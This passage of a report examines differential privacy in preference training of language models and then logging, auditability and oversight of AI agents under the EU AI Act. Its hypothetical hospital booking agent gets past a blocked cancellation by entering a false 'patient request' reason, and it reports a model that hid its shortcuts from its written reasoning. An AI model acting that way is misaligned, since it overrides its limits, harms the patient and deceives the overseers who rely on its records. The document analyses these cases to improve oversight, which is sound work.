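Here ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for that protection to fail, and researchers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

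If δ is zero, studying the trained model can multiply the odds of any guess about the record by at most e^ε. Suppose an outsider thinks a rater was equally likely to have preferred either answer. Studying the model could raise the outsider's confidence in the right answer to at most 62 per cent at ε = 0.5, 73 per cent at ε = 1, 88 per cent at ε = 2 and 99.3 per cent at ε = 5. At ε = 16 the odds could reach nearly nine million to one, so the guarantee rules out very little. These are worst cases, and real attacks often achieve much less.

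The guarantee covers a person only if that person contributed a single record. Under the simplest accounting, the limits for separate records add up, so a rater who judged 100 pairs, each protected at ε = 0.5, has a total ε of 50.

### Randomised response

The simplest way to protect a preference is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Each rater reports their true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite choice otherwise. At ε = 1, these probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

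Suppose the benefits agency asks 1,000 claimants to choose between two layouts for its letters, and 700 of them prefer layout A. The expected share of reports in favour of A is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.592

A 70 per cent majority therefore appears as 59 per cent. The agency knows the flipping probability, so it can work backwards:

(0.592 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.70

The corrected figure is right on average but much less precise. The variance of one reported choice is 0.592 × 0.408, or 0.241, and the correction divides this by 0.462², which gives 1.13. Without flipping, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the agency would need about 5.4 times as many raters (1.13/0.21) to get the same precision. At ε = 0.5, it would need nearly 20 times as many.

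If claimants trust the agency with their true choices, it can add noise to the average instead. Laplace noise, a standard type, has a standard deviation of √2/(nε) for a group of n people. The table gives the standard error of the agency's estimate, in percentage points, when 70 per cent of a group prefers A and ε = 1.

| Raters in the group | No privacy | Noise added to the average | Each choice randomly flipped |
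|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 20.2 | 33.6 |

Random flipping multiplies the error by 2.3 in groups of any size. The large group's error starts small enough that the agency can still tell that most of the 1,000 claimants prefer A, but it can no longer tell which layout most of the 50 want. Those 50 might be blind claimants who use screen readers. Adding noise to the average barely changes the large group's error. It raises the error for the group of ten by about 40 per cent, because each person accounts for a tenth of that group's average and the noise has to be large enough to hide any one of them.

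### Adding noise to training

A language model has billions of parameters, and training adjusts them in many small steps. The gradient of an example is the list of parameter changes that would affect the model's error on that example most quickly, and training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, limits what each example contributes to these steps:

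1. The algorithm picks a batch of examples and calculates a separate gradient g for each.
2. It clips each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/length of g), where C is a fixed limit. If C is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise large enough to hide the most that any one example could have contributed.
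4. It uses the noisy average to adjust the model.
5. It adds the privacy loss from this step to a running total, and training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

The simplest way to account for privacy loss is to add the ε values of steps that use the same records, so two steps at ε = 0.5 give a total of 1. If the steps use separate records, the total is only the largest ε among them. Further calculations on a private result add nothing to the total if they do not use the original data again. More refined accounting gives a smaller total for the same noise.

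When Du, Liu and Cao trained GPT-2 with differential privacy, the exposure of the secret code fell sharply, even with a fairly large privacy budget. The success of attacks to determine whether a text had been in the training data also fell sharply, although tightening the budget further barely reduced their success. The formal guarantee was much weaker than these results suggest, because it covered only one copy of the sentence. For 92 copies, the limit on ε is 92 times as high.

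DP-SGD has worked less well for preference training. Jiang and colleagues used it for DPO on Alibaba's three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, with a very loose privacy budget of ε = 16. The resulting model ranked the preferred answer higher in 55 per cent of test pairs, compared with 64 per cent after ordinary DPO and 50 per cent for guessing. Training took six times as long, and larger models ran out of memory because the method needs a separate gradient for every example. The researchers varied the clipping limit but kept the learning rate and batch size from non-private DPO. Those settings often work poorly for private training, so the test may overstate the drop in accuracy.

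*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with DP-AdamW. This method adds noise in a similar way but uses AdamW, a popular training algorithm for language models that adapts the size of each parameter's updates. The researchers trained Llama-8B with DPO and had a separate reward model score its answers to 300 prompts.

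| Privacy budget ε | DP-AdamW | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.598 | 1.525 |
| 1 | 1.493 | 1.498 |
| 2 | 1.702 | 1.589 |
| 3 | 1.881 | 1.686 |
| 5 | 1.880 | 1.612 |
| No limit | 1.873 | 1.647 |

Chen and colleagues recommend privacy budgets (ε) between 2 and 5. At ε = 2, DP-AdamW falls well short of its score without a privacy limit, but from ε = 3 it matches that score. Its lead over DP-SGD is 0.23 even with no privacy limit, compared with 0.20 at ε = 3, so most of the improvement seems to come from a better training algorithm and little from handling privacy better.

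The model also scored higher with a privacy budget of zero than with ε = 1, even though a budget of zero lets a model learn essentially nothing from the data. The published algorithm clips the average gradient of each batch, whereas DP-SGD clips each example's gradient. With batches of 256, one example could then change the entire clipped average instead of about 1/256 of it, so the same privacy should require far more noise. It is hard to see how training with that much noise could match training with none. Some scores in the paper's text also differ from those in its tables. The study is therefore weak evidence that privacy protection lowers scores only slightly at ε = 3.

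### Hiding only which answer a rater preferred

Jiang and colleagues' own method, PrivDPO, published in August 2026, adds less noise by protecting only the rater's choice. For one pair of answers, the DPO gradient is

−β × ψ × v

The direction v depends on the text of the question and answers. The number ψ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model currently favours the rejected answer. If the rater had made the opposite choice, ψ would become ψ − 1 and v would stay the same. Anyone who knows the text can therefore learn the rater's choice from a single number, so protecting that choice doesn't require adding noise in billions of other directions.

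PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two random values:

ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, the method adds 0.58 to ψ with probability 0.73 and subtracts 1.58 with probability 0.27, so the changes cancel out on average. If ψ is 0.4, the result is either 0.98 or −1.18. If the rater had preferred the other answer, the same two values would occur with their probabilities reversed. An observer who sees 0.98 can therefore multiply the odds of a guess about the rater's preference by at most 2.7.

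PrivDPO multiplies each example's loss by a random weight, which adds almost nothing to the training time. Developers usually train a model to imitate the preferred answers before applying DPO, and that step would also reveal which answer in each pair was preferred. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by training the model equally on both answers.

The experiments compared PrivDPO with uncorrected randomised response and with the Duchi and Piecewise mechanisms, two general methods for hiding a number that lies within a known range. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data in which each model ranked the preferred answer higher.

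| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 54.6 | 58.6 | 59.0 |
| Duchi, ε = 0.5 | 55.3 | 56.9 | 56.6 |
| Piecewise, ε = 0.5 | 53.6 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Duchi, ε = 1 | 56.7 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Piecewise, ε = 1 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
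| Ordinary DPO | 62.5 | 64.8 | 66.2 |

PrivDPO performed best of the private methods in every column. Its accuracy was 1.2 to 2.7 points below ordinary DPO's at ε = 1, and 5.1 to 5.6 points below at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the tighter privacy budget, the attacker's advantage fell from 7.4–9.8 points to less than one point. GPT-4.1 chose PrivDPO's written answers over ordinary DPO's in 40 to 49 per cent of comparisons on the same data.

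On larger Qwen models at ε = 0.5, the method was more accurate than randomised response. It scored 63.2 per cent against 58.9 with 7 billion parameters, 65.6 against 59.1 with 14 billion, and 65.2 against 55.5 with 32 billion. Jiang and colleagues did not report results for ordinary DPO at these sizes, so we don't know how much accuracy the larger models lose to privacy protection.

PrivDPO is more closely related to randomised response than this comparison suggests. Suppose a developer flips each choice with probability 0.27 and then trains on a loss that corrects for the flips:

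(0.73 × loss for the reported choice − 0.27 × loss for the opposite choice) / 0.46

For DPO, this produces the same two values that PrivDPO uses at ε = 1. PrivDPO's advantage therefore comes from the correction, which the randomised-response baseline lacked. As it did for the agency's survey, the correction makes the gradients right on average but leaves them noisy, so a small group of raters still loses much of its influence.

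Flipping has two practical advantages over PrivDPO. Raters can flip their own choices before sending them, so the developer never learns the true ones. With PrivDPO, the developer starts with the true choices and has to protect them in storage. A developer can also train on flipped choices any number of times without further privacy loss. PrivDPO draws new random values on each pass through the data, so a second pass would double the privacy budget, and all the reported experiments used one pass.

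The experiments mostly used a single random seed. In preliminary runs with other seeds, accuracy varied by about one point, so the smallest differences in the table could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues protect a single choice and leave protecting a whole person for future work.

### Protecting questions and answers too

PrivDPO is unsuitable when the question itself is private. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks a chatbot about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The question includes no name, but the details together might identify the person. Claimants' letters to the benefits agency would contain similar details.

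Cho and Sun's method, from March 2026, protects the question, both answers and the preference together. It uses the whole privacy budget to train the reward model, and the language model never has access to the private data. The language model writes several answers to a new question, and the private reward model picks the one with the highest score. This step uses no additional privacy budget.

Their reward model is also easier to train privately than a language model. The researchers keep an existing model fixed and train only a final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. When these representations have limited length, the layer's gradients have a known maximum length, so the developer can set the clipping limit at that maximum and avoid distorting the gradients. A language model's gradients can be arbitrarily large, because the probability of an answer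 can be arbitrarily close to zero.

For a simplified version of the method, Cho and Sun prove that the loss compared with the best possible model is at most of the order of

d/(βn) + d/(βn²ε²)

where n is the number of preference pairs, d is the number of trained parameters and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. The second divided by the first is 1/(nε²), so the relative cost of privacy shrinks as the dataset grows. This is the same advantage that the agency gained by adding noise to an average instead of to each person's choice. PrivDPO adds noise to every choice and does not have this advantage.

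In simulations with 1,000 pairs, ε = 1 and a strong drift penalty, the private reward model achieved 57 per cent of the possible improvement. Private DPO made the model worse than no training, by 3.8 times the possible improvement. With a weaker penalty and only 100 pairs, private DPO did better than the private reward model, because the reward model had large errors with so few pairs and these errors matter more when the penalty is weak.

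Cho and Sun then trained on 32,000 pairs from the Anthropic data with Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. The rival methods were private DPO and a private version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that used half the data for the reward model and half for the language model. These are their scores on 8,000 test pairs:

| Method | ε = 0.5 (%) | ε = 1 (%) | ε = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
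| Private reward model | 58.9 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| Private DPO | 51.9 | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Private RLHF | 53.0 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

The scores measure different things. The reward model succeeds when it gives the preferred answer a higher reward. With the other two methods, the language model succeeds when it assigns the preferred answer a higher total probability. Longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities, so a language model could learn the raters' preferences and still score badly.

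Cho and Sun also report no result for an ordinary reward model trained without noise, so it is hard to tell how much privacy protection reduced accuracy. Quadrupling the privacy budget improved accuracy by less than one point. They attribute this small gain to the fixed model, whose representations limit what the final layer can learn. If they are right, the noise reduced accuracy only slightly, but it might reduce the accuracy of a better reward model more.

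The method also cannot improve the answers it chooses from. In one example, a user asked for the phone number of a company's chief executive. When the language model wrote two or four candidate answers, the reward model picked one with an invented number. With eight or more candidates, it picked a refusal.

### Whether private training harms some groups

Clipping can reduce a minority's influence before the algorithm adds any noise. Minority examples often have larger gradients because the model has trained on fewer similar cases and makes larger errors on them. Suppose a batch contains 90 majority examples, each with a gradient of length 1, and 10 minority examples, each with a gradient of length 4. The minority contributes 40 of the 130 units of total gradient length, or 31 per cent. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 reduces that share to 10 of 100 units, or 10 per cent.

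*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2019 Bagdasaryan and co-authors applied DP-SGD to tasks that included classifying faces and judging the sentiment of tweets, and that accuracy fell most for under-represented groups. Later researchers found that even a small imbalance between groups could cause this disparity. A majority could also lose more accuracy than a minority if the majority's cases were harder. Very strict privacy sometimes narrowed the gap, but only because the models' predictions became nearly random for everyone.

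In 2023 de Oliveira and co-authors suggested an easier remedy. They found that choosing the learning rate, batch size and other settings specifically for private training could avoid the harm to fairness. Researchers had usually reused the settings they had chosen for a non-private model.

Demelius and colleagues tested private training in October 2025 on six datasets of tables and images at ε = 5. With settings reused from the non-private model, private training lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Choosing new settings for the private model improved overall accuracy on all six. Of the four datasets where the gap had widened, the new settings eliminated the increase on one, reduced it on another and made no significant difference on the other two.

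The answer also depended on how Demelius and colleagues measured fairness. On a dataset for predicting income, private training widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the gap in how well the model ranked people by income. They then tried a version of DP-SGD that scales all gradients by the same factor, to preserve the differences between them. With settings chosen for each method, this version narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets.

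Developers who use private training should therefore choose its settings separately and still check each group's results. Trying many settings on the same data also causes some privacy loss, which the reported ε usually leaves out. These experiments used small classifiers, so their results may not apply to language models.

### Stereotypes in a privately trained language model

Privacy protection might also reduce bias, since a model that memorises less might pick up fewer stereotypes. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) examined this in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* using VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD at a privacy budget of ε = 2. As of May 2026, they knew of no other publicly available language model pretrained this way.

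They first compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences in each pair, one of which fitted a stereotype. The table shows how often each model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 per cent means no preference.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B (%) | Gemma 3 1B (%) | Gemma 2 2B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
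| WinoBias, grammar leaves the answer open | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, grammar settles the answer | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

VaultGemma had the weakest preference for stereotypes in four of the five tests. The difference was largest in sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people and a model might rely on stereotypes about their jobs. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise made the model learn such associations less strongly.

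Both of the other models differ from VaultGemma in more than privacy protection. Gemma 3 1B is the same size but from a newer family, and Gemma 2 2B is from the same family but twice as large. VaultGemma was also slightly worse at distinguishing meaningful sentences from irrelevant ones, and on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the models that were better at this also had stronger stereotypes. VaultGemma may therefore be less stereotyped partly because it learned less about language overall, much as forgetting alone lowered the stereotype score in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

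The benefit was inconsistent when the models generated text. Tenorio and colleagues gave them the beginnings of texts about men and women or about Black and white people, and compared the continuations for each pair of groups. VaultGemma had the smallest gap in how respectfully it described the groups in three of four comparisons, but it never had the smallest gap in positive or negative tone. In one test, its gap in tone between men and women was 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for each of the other models.

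Two further tests revealed little because VaultGemma could barely do the tasks. Its accuracy was 49 to 59 per cent at predicting people's incomes, where guessing would give 50, and 31 to 36 per cent on multiple-choice questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA, where guessing would give 33. Its wrong answers on that benchmark did not lean towards or against stereotypes, but random guessing would produce the same result.

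Private training may have the opposite effect when developers apply it to an existing model. Tenorio and colleagues cite 2024 work by Srivastava and co-authors, who found that private fine-tuning could make a model's output more stereotyped. Their explanation is that examples contradicting a stereotype lose influence during private training. This finding may be more relevant to an organisation such as the benefits agency than VaultGemma's results, because such an organisation is much more likely to adapt an existing model than to pretrain its own.

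## Building systems that can be held to account

The European Union's AI Act makes part of accountability a technical requirement. "High-risk" AI systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, Future of Life Institute). These records must help people identify new risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use (*Article 12 Record-Keeping*, Mishcon de Reya).

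Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text, to manage outpatient appointments. The agent is allowed to cancel an appointment only if the patient has asked or a clinician has approved. It cancels a heart patient's check-up without either, and she finds out when she arrives at the clinic.

### Duties under the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, here the company that built the agent, and the deployer, here the hospital. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

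The provider (under Article 19) and the hospital (under Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period under Article 19 (Future of Life Institute's copy). Deployers such as the hospital must also report serious incidents to the provider and then to the authorities, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains.

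None of these duties applied in December 2026. The general starting date had been August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

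The booking agent might not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding, on behalf of public authorities, who is eligible for essential services such as health care. An agent that only moves bookings could fall outside that list, but one that decides which patients can wait is more likely to be covered.

Even a high-risk system stays exempt if it was on the market before the duties started to apply to it and its design has not changed significantly since. Later copies are also exempt, so a private hospital could buy the agent in 2029 and have none of these duties if the company first sold the same model before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

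*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports a workshop of 30 experts, points out that data protection law already requires the hospital to show that it handles personal data lawfully and fairly. The paper also warns that naming a human supervisor does not amount to oversight. The supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A receptionist who receives a list of cancellations at the end of each day has the authority to reverse one, but may learn of it too late to do so.

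### What the record has to establish

Suppose a second agent, which plans clinic capacity, had asked the booking agent to free a slot for an urgent case. The booking agent tried to cancel the check-up at 14:02, and the hospital's software blocked it because nobody had approved the cancellation. At 14:03 the agent tried again with "patient request" as the reason, and succeeded. An investigator would need the following records.

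| Question | Record needed | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Every attempt to change a booking, including failed ones, with its time, content and result | A blocked attempt at 14:02 and a successful one at 14:03 |
| Which rule did the agent break? | The rule in force, the reason given, and the message or approval behind that reason | It cancelled without a patient's request or a clinician's approval |
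| Who authorised the action? | Each link back to the person who set the task, with the limits of the authority given | A manager let the planning agent ask for free slots, but nobody authorised this cancellation |
| Who must put it right? | A named role with the power to restore the booking, and a deadline | The clinic manager, by the end of the next working day |

The agent wrote the words "patient request", so they are not evidence that the patient asked for anything. The record has to link the reason to her message. The hospital's software could then block any cancellation without such a link.

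To fill in the last row, the hospital has to decide who answers for a wrongful cancellation, and to whom, before anything goes wrong. A log of the agent's actions cannot supply this information. The hospital may need to name more than one person, because the clinic manager can restore the booking, but perhaps only the provider can stop the agent from trying to cancel it again with a new reason.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures arise between people and software, from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If a clinician had approved the cancellation on a screen that hid the patient's condition, an ordinary log would show only a valid approval. No authority has yet had to decide whether Article 12 requires more than an ordinary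 log.

### Measuring auditability

A system is auditable if authorised outsiders can reconstruct what it did and check whether it followed the rules. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they divide into five dimensions with measures for each.

Suppose the booking agent took five relevant actions: it received the request, searched the bookings, made the blocked attempt, cancelled the check-up and offered the slot to the urgent patient. The hospital's log omits the blocked attempt. For the other four actions, it records the tool, time and result, but not the content or who requested the action.

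| Dimension | Main measure | Score for this log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions recorded, and share of necessary details kept for each | 4 of 5 actions, 3 of 5 details |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that an auditor can identify | 2 of 4 phases |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle | 2 of 3 rules |
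| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions traceable to whoever started them | 0 of 5 actions |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes, from level 0 to level 3 | Level 0 |

The phases are preparation, the first attempt, the retry and the new offer. The log omits the blocked first attempt, so nobody can tell that the successful attempt was a retry, and both of those phases are lost. The three rules require the agent to work in office hours, use only the booking tool and have a request or approval for each cancellation. The log is enough to check the first two rules.

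At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, people can add entries but not delete or reorder them. At level 2, each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data in the previous entry. At level 3, the system also signs the entries digitally so outsiders can check them.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail the log never records, the log cannot settle whether the rule was followed, however many events it contains. They admit that this is not a deep result, and it depends on defining a rule as settled only when every necessary detail is present. But one detail can be enough to show a violation. If cancellations required approval and had to happen before noon, a cancellation logged at 14:03 would break the rule even if the log didn't record approvals. The result still matters for designers because most logs that omit approvals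 cannot be repaired later.

A system counts as auditable when each main measure passes a threshold, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them. High averages can also be misleading, because a log that recorded 99 of 100 actions would score 99 per cent even if the missing one were the wrongful cancellation.

### Detecting, enforcing and recovering

Auditability depends on work at three stages. Before deployment, developers can *detect* gaps by examining the code, and might find, for example, that the cancellation function has no approval step. While the agent runs, software can *enforce* rules by checking each action and recording the decision. Afterwards, investigators can *recover* what happened from whatever evidence remains. Nian and colleagues tested each stage separately, using tools they had developed, but did not fully audit any one system.

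For detection, Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source projects with a program called Agent Audit. It reported 617 security problems and rated 44 per cent of them critical. In 64 per cent of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. They reason that code with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, and they call the result a lower bound on the problem.

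That description is doubtful, because some of the reported problems may not be real. Only 134 were in the program's highest confidence category. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, a later version of the program produced 680 findings and classified 615 of them as probably false, mostly because they concerned permissions that the developers had granted on purpose. The scan also did not measure logging directly, and a tool's log can be complete or missing whether or not the tool is secure.

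The enforcement test used Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had assembled and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and one call in a hundred was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay hardly matters. Aegis also produced signed records at level 3.

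This is good evidence that checking and recording actions need not slow an agent down. The evidence on catching bad actions is weaker. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, catching all of them would be consistent with missing about 6 per cent of attacks in general. The wrongful cancellation was not an attack, so a check would stop it only if the hospital had written a suitable rule and the software could verify the request.

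The delay figure also leaves out the time staff spend on false alarms. If the hospital's agents made 10,000 harmless calls a day, the same error rate would produce 120 false alarms. A receptionist who needed two minutes for each would spend four hours a day on them.

The recovery test covered cases where logs are missing. Implicit execution tracing uses a secret key to make slight statistical changes to each agent's word choice. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens, or word fragments, to the right agent.

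In a harder test, Nian and colleagues removed every agent identifier. The method then scored 21.5 to 24.5 per cent at identifying agents, while the alternatives scored at most 4.2 per cent. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, so the result is impressive only if the scoring was much stricter than counting correct guesses, as the alternatives' low scores suggest.

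This method could help the hospital to show which agent wrote the cancellation letter, but only if the provider had installed it beforehand. It could not show whether anyone had approved the cancellation, because the cancellation itself is a change in a database and contains no choice of words to analyse.

### Recording identity and reasoning

An international group of researchers and companies took a similar position in July 2026. Their companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). This means that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards.

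The principle assigns work more clearly than the five dimensions do. Under it, agent developers should build the logs and an interface where users can see what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent. But the principle includes no way to measure compliance, so two companies could both claim to follow it while keeping very different logs. The interface might also do little for the patient, because the hospital is the agent's user.

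Traceable identity is a separate principle that covers who authorised an action. Each agent should carry credentials that prove which agent it is, on whose behalf it acts and what it may do. The credentials should expire, and agents should not be able to pass them on. The planning agent's credentials could show that it was allowed to request a slot but not to order a cancellation.

Bengio and colleagues also want developers to record the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, while Nian and colleagues focus on actions with outside effects. A record of the reasoning could help here because it might show whether the agent had confused two patients' messages or had entered a false reason to get past the check, and the hospital would fix these faults differently.

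However, a model's written reasoning is not always complete. In October 2026 Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often, and took a larger share of them without mentioning them. Auditors should therefore check the reasoning against the model's actions, and should not treat silence about a shortcut as evidence that the model took none.

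### Traceable but not justified

A system can trace an action perfectly even if the action should never have happened. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) distinguishes provenance (where something came from), traceability (how the pieces relate), and justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time permitted the next step). Only a test of justifiability gives the system a reason to block that step.

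Azarang studies decisions to release AI systems. In the case that prompted the work, an automated process approved a release although the field identifying the tested system was empty in all 14 evidence records. To be justifiable, a release must meet four conditions:

1. The software that people tested is the software they deploy.
2. The model version, instructions, tools and other settings that affect behaviour are also the same.
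3. The test results come from that configuration and not from an earlier one.
4. Someone entitled to approve the release has approved it, and the approval covers this version and came at the right point relative to the evidence.

Suppose the provider tested the booking agent in March under the name "Scheduler 3" and changed its instructions in April without changing the name. The records would link the test, the approval and the cancellation to Scheduler 3, without showing that the instructions had changed. A hash of the instructions would have changed, so comparing hashes before release could have stopped the April version.

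Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running AI models and found none that records a hash of this whole configuration by default. Of the 27 that run models or agents, 16 record a fixed version by default, usually as a number or name. The survey is one independent researcher's work. It covers what the documentation describes, so a customer might still build such a record. Azarang also examined 15 public projects that use tools to certify their releases. Only seven had published enough for an outsider to check, and five of those met their declared standard.

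The same idea can apply to a single action. If a clinician approved the cancellation at 14:10, the approval came seven minutes too late. An approval to remove duplicate bookings would not cover the cancellation even if it were given in time. Software can check an approval's timing and scope before the agent acts. But these checks are formal, as Azarang acknowledges, and a clinician's careless approval of a harmful cancellation would pass them.

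Logs cannot show that a rule is a good one. Cranefield and Oren describe an imaginary earthquake in which a delivery robot meets an obstacle that is not on its map, and wounded people wait hours for supplies. The human operator asks why the robot did not request a new map. It replies that its rules allow this only if its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The robot followed its rules, so the operator changes them. The operator also postpones maintenance so that drones can make maps more often, and several drones later break down. A good log would help people reconstruct each decision, but they would still have to judge whether the decisions were sensible.

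### When the record becomes surveillance

The log that could help the heart patient also contains her condition, her messages and the name of her clinic. It shows when each receptionist handled a cancellation, so a manager could use it to measure how fast the receptionists work. Jenkins and colleagues call this conflict a paradox of traceability, because the records that make a system accountable can also be a form of surveillance. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that attackers can target logs too.

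Differential privacy would not help much here, because it hides what any one person's record contributes, and this investigation is about one person's record.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy protections would leave a record good enough for an audit. Jenkins and colleagues list several protections but do not measure their drawbacks. How each protection works gives some idea of its drawbacks.

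**Layered access** means showing different people different parts of the record. Reception staff might see only that a cancellation took place, a complaints officer might see the reason and approval, and a tribunal might see the patient's messages. This protects the patient from curious or careless employees, but it slows investigations, and somebody has to decide who may see what and record who looked. The hospital still holds all the data, so the layers give little protection against an attacker who gets past them.

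**Selective disclosure** lets the hospital prove one fact without revealing the rest. The system can combine each detail with a random number, hash the result, and sign the list of hashes. To show a tribunal the approval field, the hospital reveals that field and its random number, and the tribunal checks that they produce the signed hash, without seeing the diagnosis. Without the random numbers, an outsider could hash every common diagnosis and look for a match.

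This method requires designers to divide the record into suitable fields in advance. It also lets the hospital choose which facts to reveal. If the hospital disclosed the successful cancellation but not the blocked attempt, everything the tribunal saw would be true but misleading. The tribunal therefore needs the power to make the hospital disclose more.

**Retention limits** protect people from later leaks and from new uses of old data. If the agent handles 400 cancellations a month, a six-month limit leaves 2,400 in the log at any time, and a two-year limit leaves 9,600. But under the six-month limit, a patient who learns after nine months that the missed check-up delayed her diagnosis would find the record already deleted. The hospital could reduce this problem by deleting routine messages early, keeping a brief record of each cancellation for longer, and preserving everything once someone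 complains. It cannot promise patients that it will always delete data on schedule, since a court may order it to keep data.

Tamper-evident storage protects the accuracy of the record but not the patient's privacy. If someone alters entry 40 in a chain of hashes, its new hash will not match the one stored in entry 41. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, and a hospital that holds its own signing key could sign the altered version. An outside body should therefore receive the latest hash at regular intervals. Even then, the chain cannot show that an entry was false when the agent wrote it.

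The chain also makes deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks it. One solution is to encrypt each patient's details with a separate key, store them outside the chain, and keep only a hash of the encrypted details in the chain. The hospital can then destroy the key when the retention period ends. However, the hospital has to manage many keys, and accidentally losing one would destroy evidence it still needed.

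Checking for discrimination can require sensitive personal data. Suppose patients complain that the agent cancels disabled people's appointments more often than others'. The hospital needs to know who is disabled to find out whether this is true. An article that the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026 allows organisations to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. It forbids them to give other parties access, and requires them to delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Those conditions protect patients, but they may prevent an outside auditor from repeating the check. The hospital could share its method and the totals for each group, but the auditor would have to trust the totals.

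## What surveys and interviews show about practice

Surveys, code reviews and interviews give some idea of how far organisations keep the records and data that accountability and fairness require.

### How record-keeping changes work

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that a demand for records can change the work the records are meant to describe. They build on the idea of "capture", which Philip Agre introduced in 1993. Before a computer can track a job, somebody has to divide the job into units the computer can register and then get people to work in those units. Chappidi and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when organisations keep records to answer for their algorithms, and they call this accountability capture.

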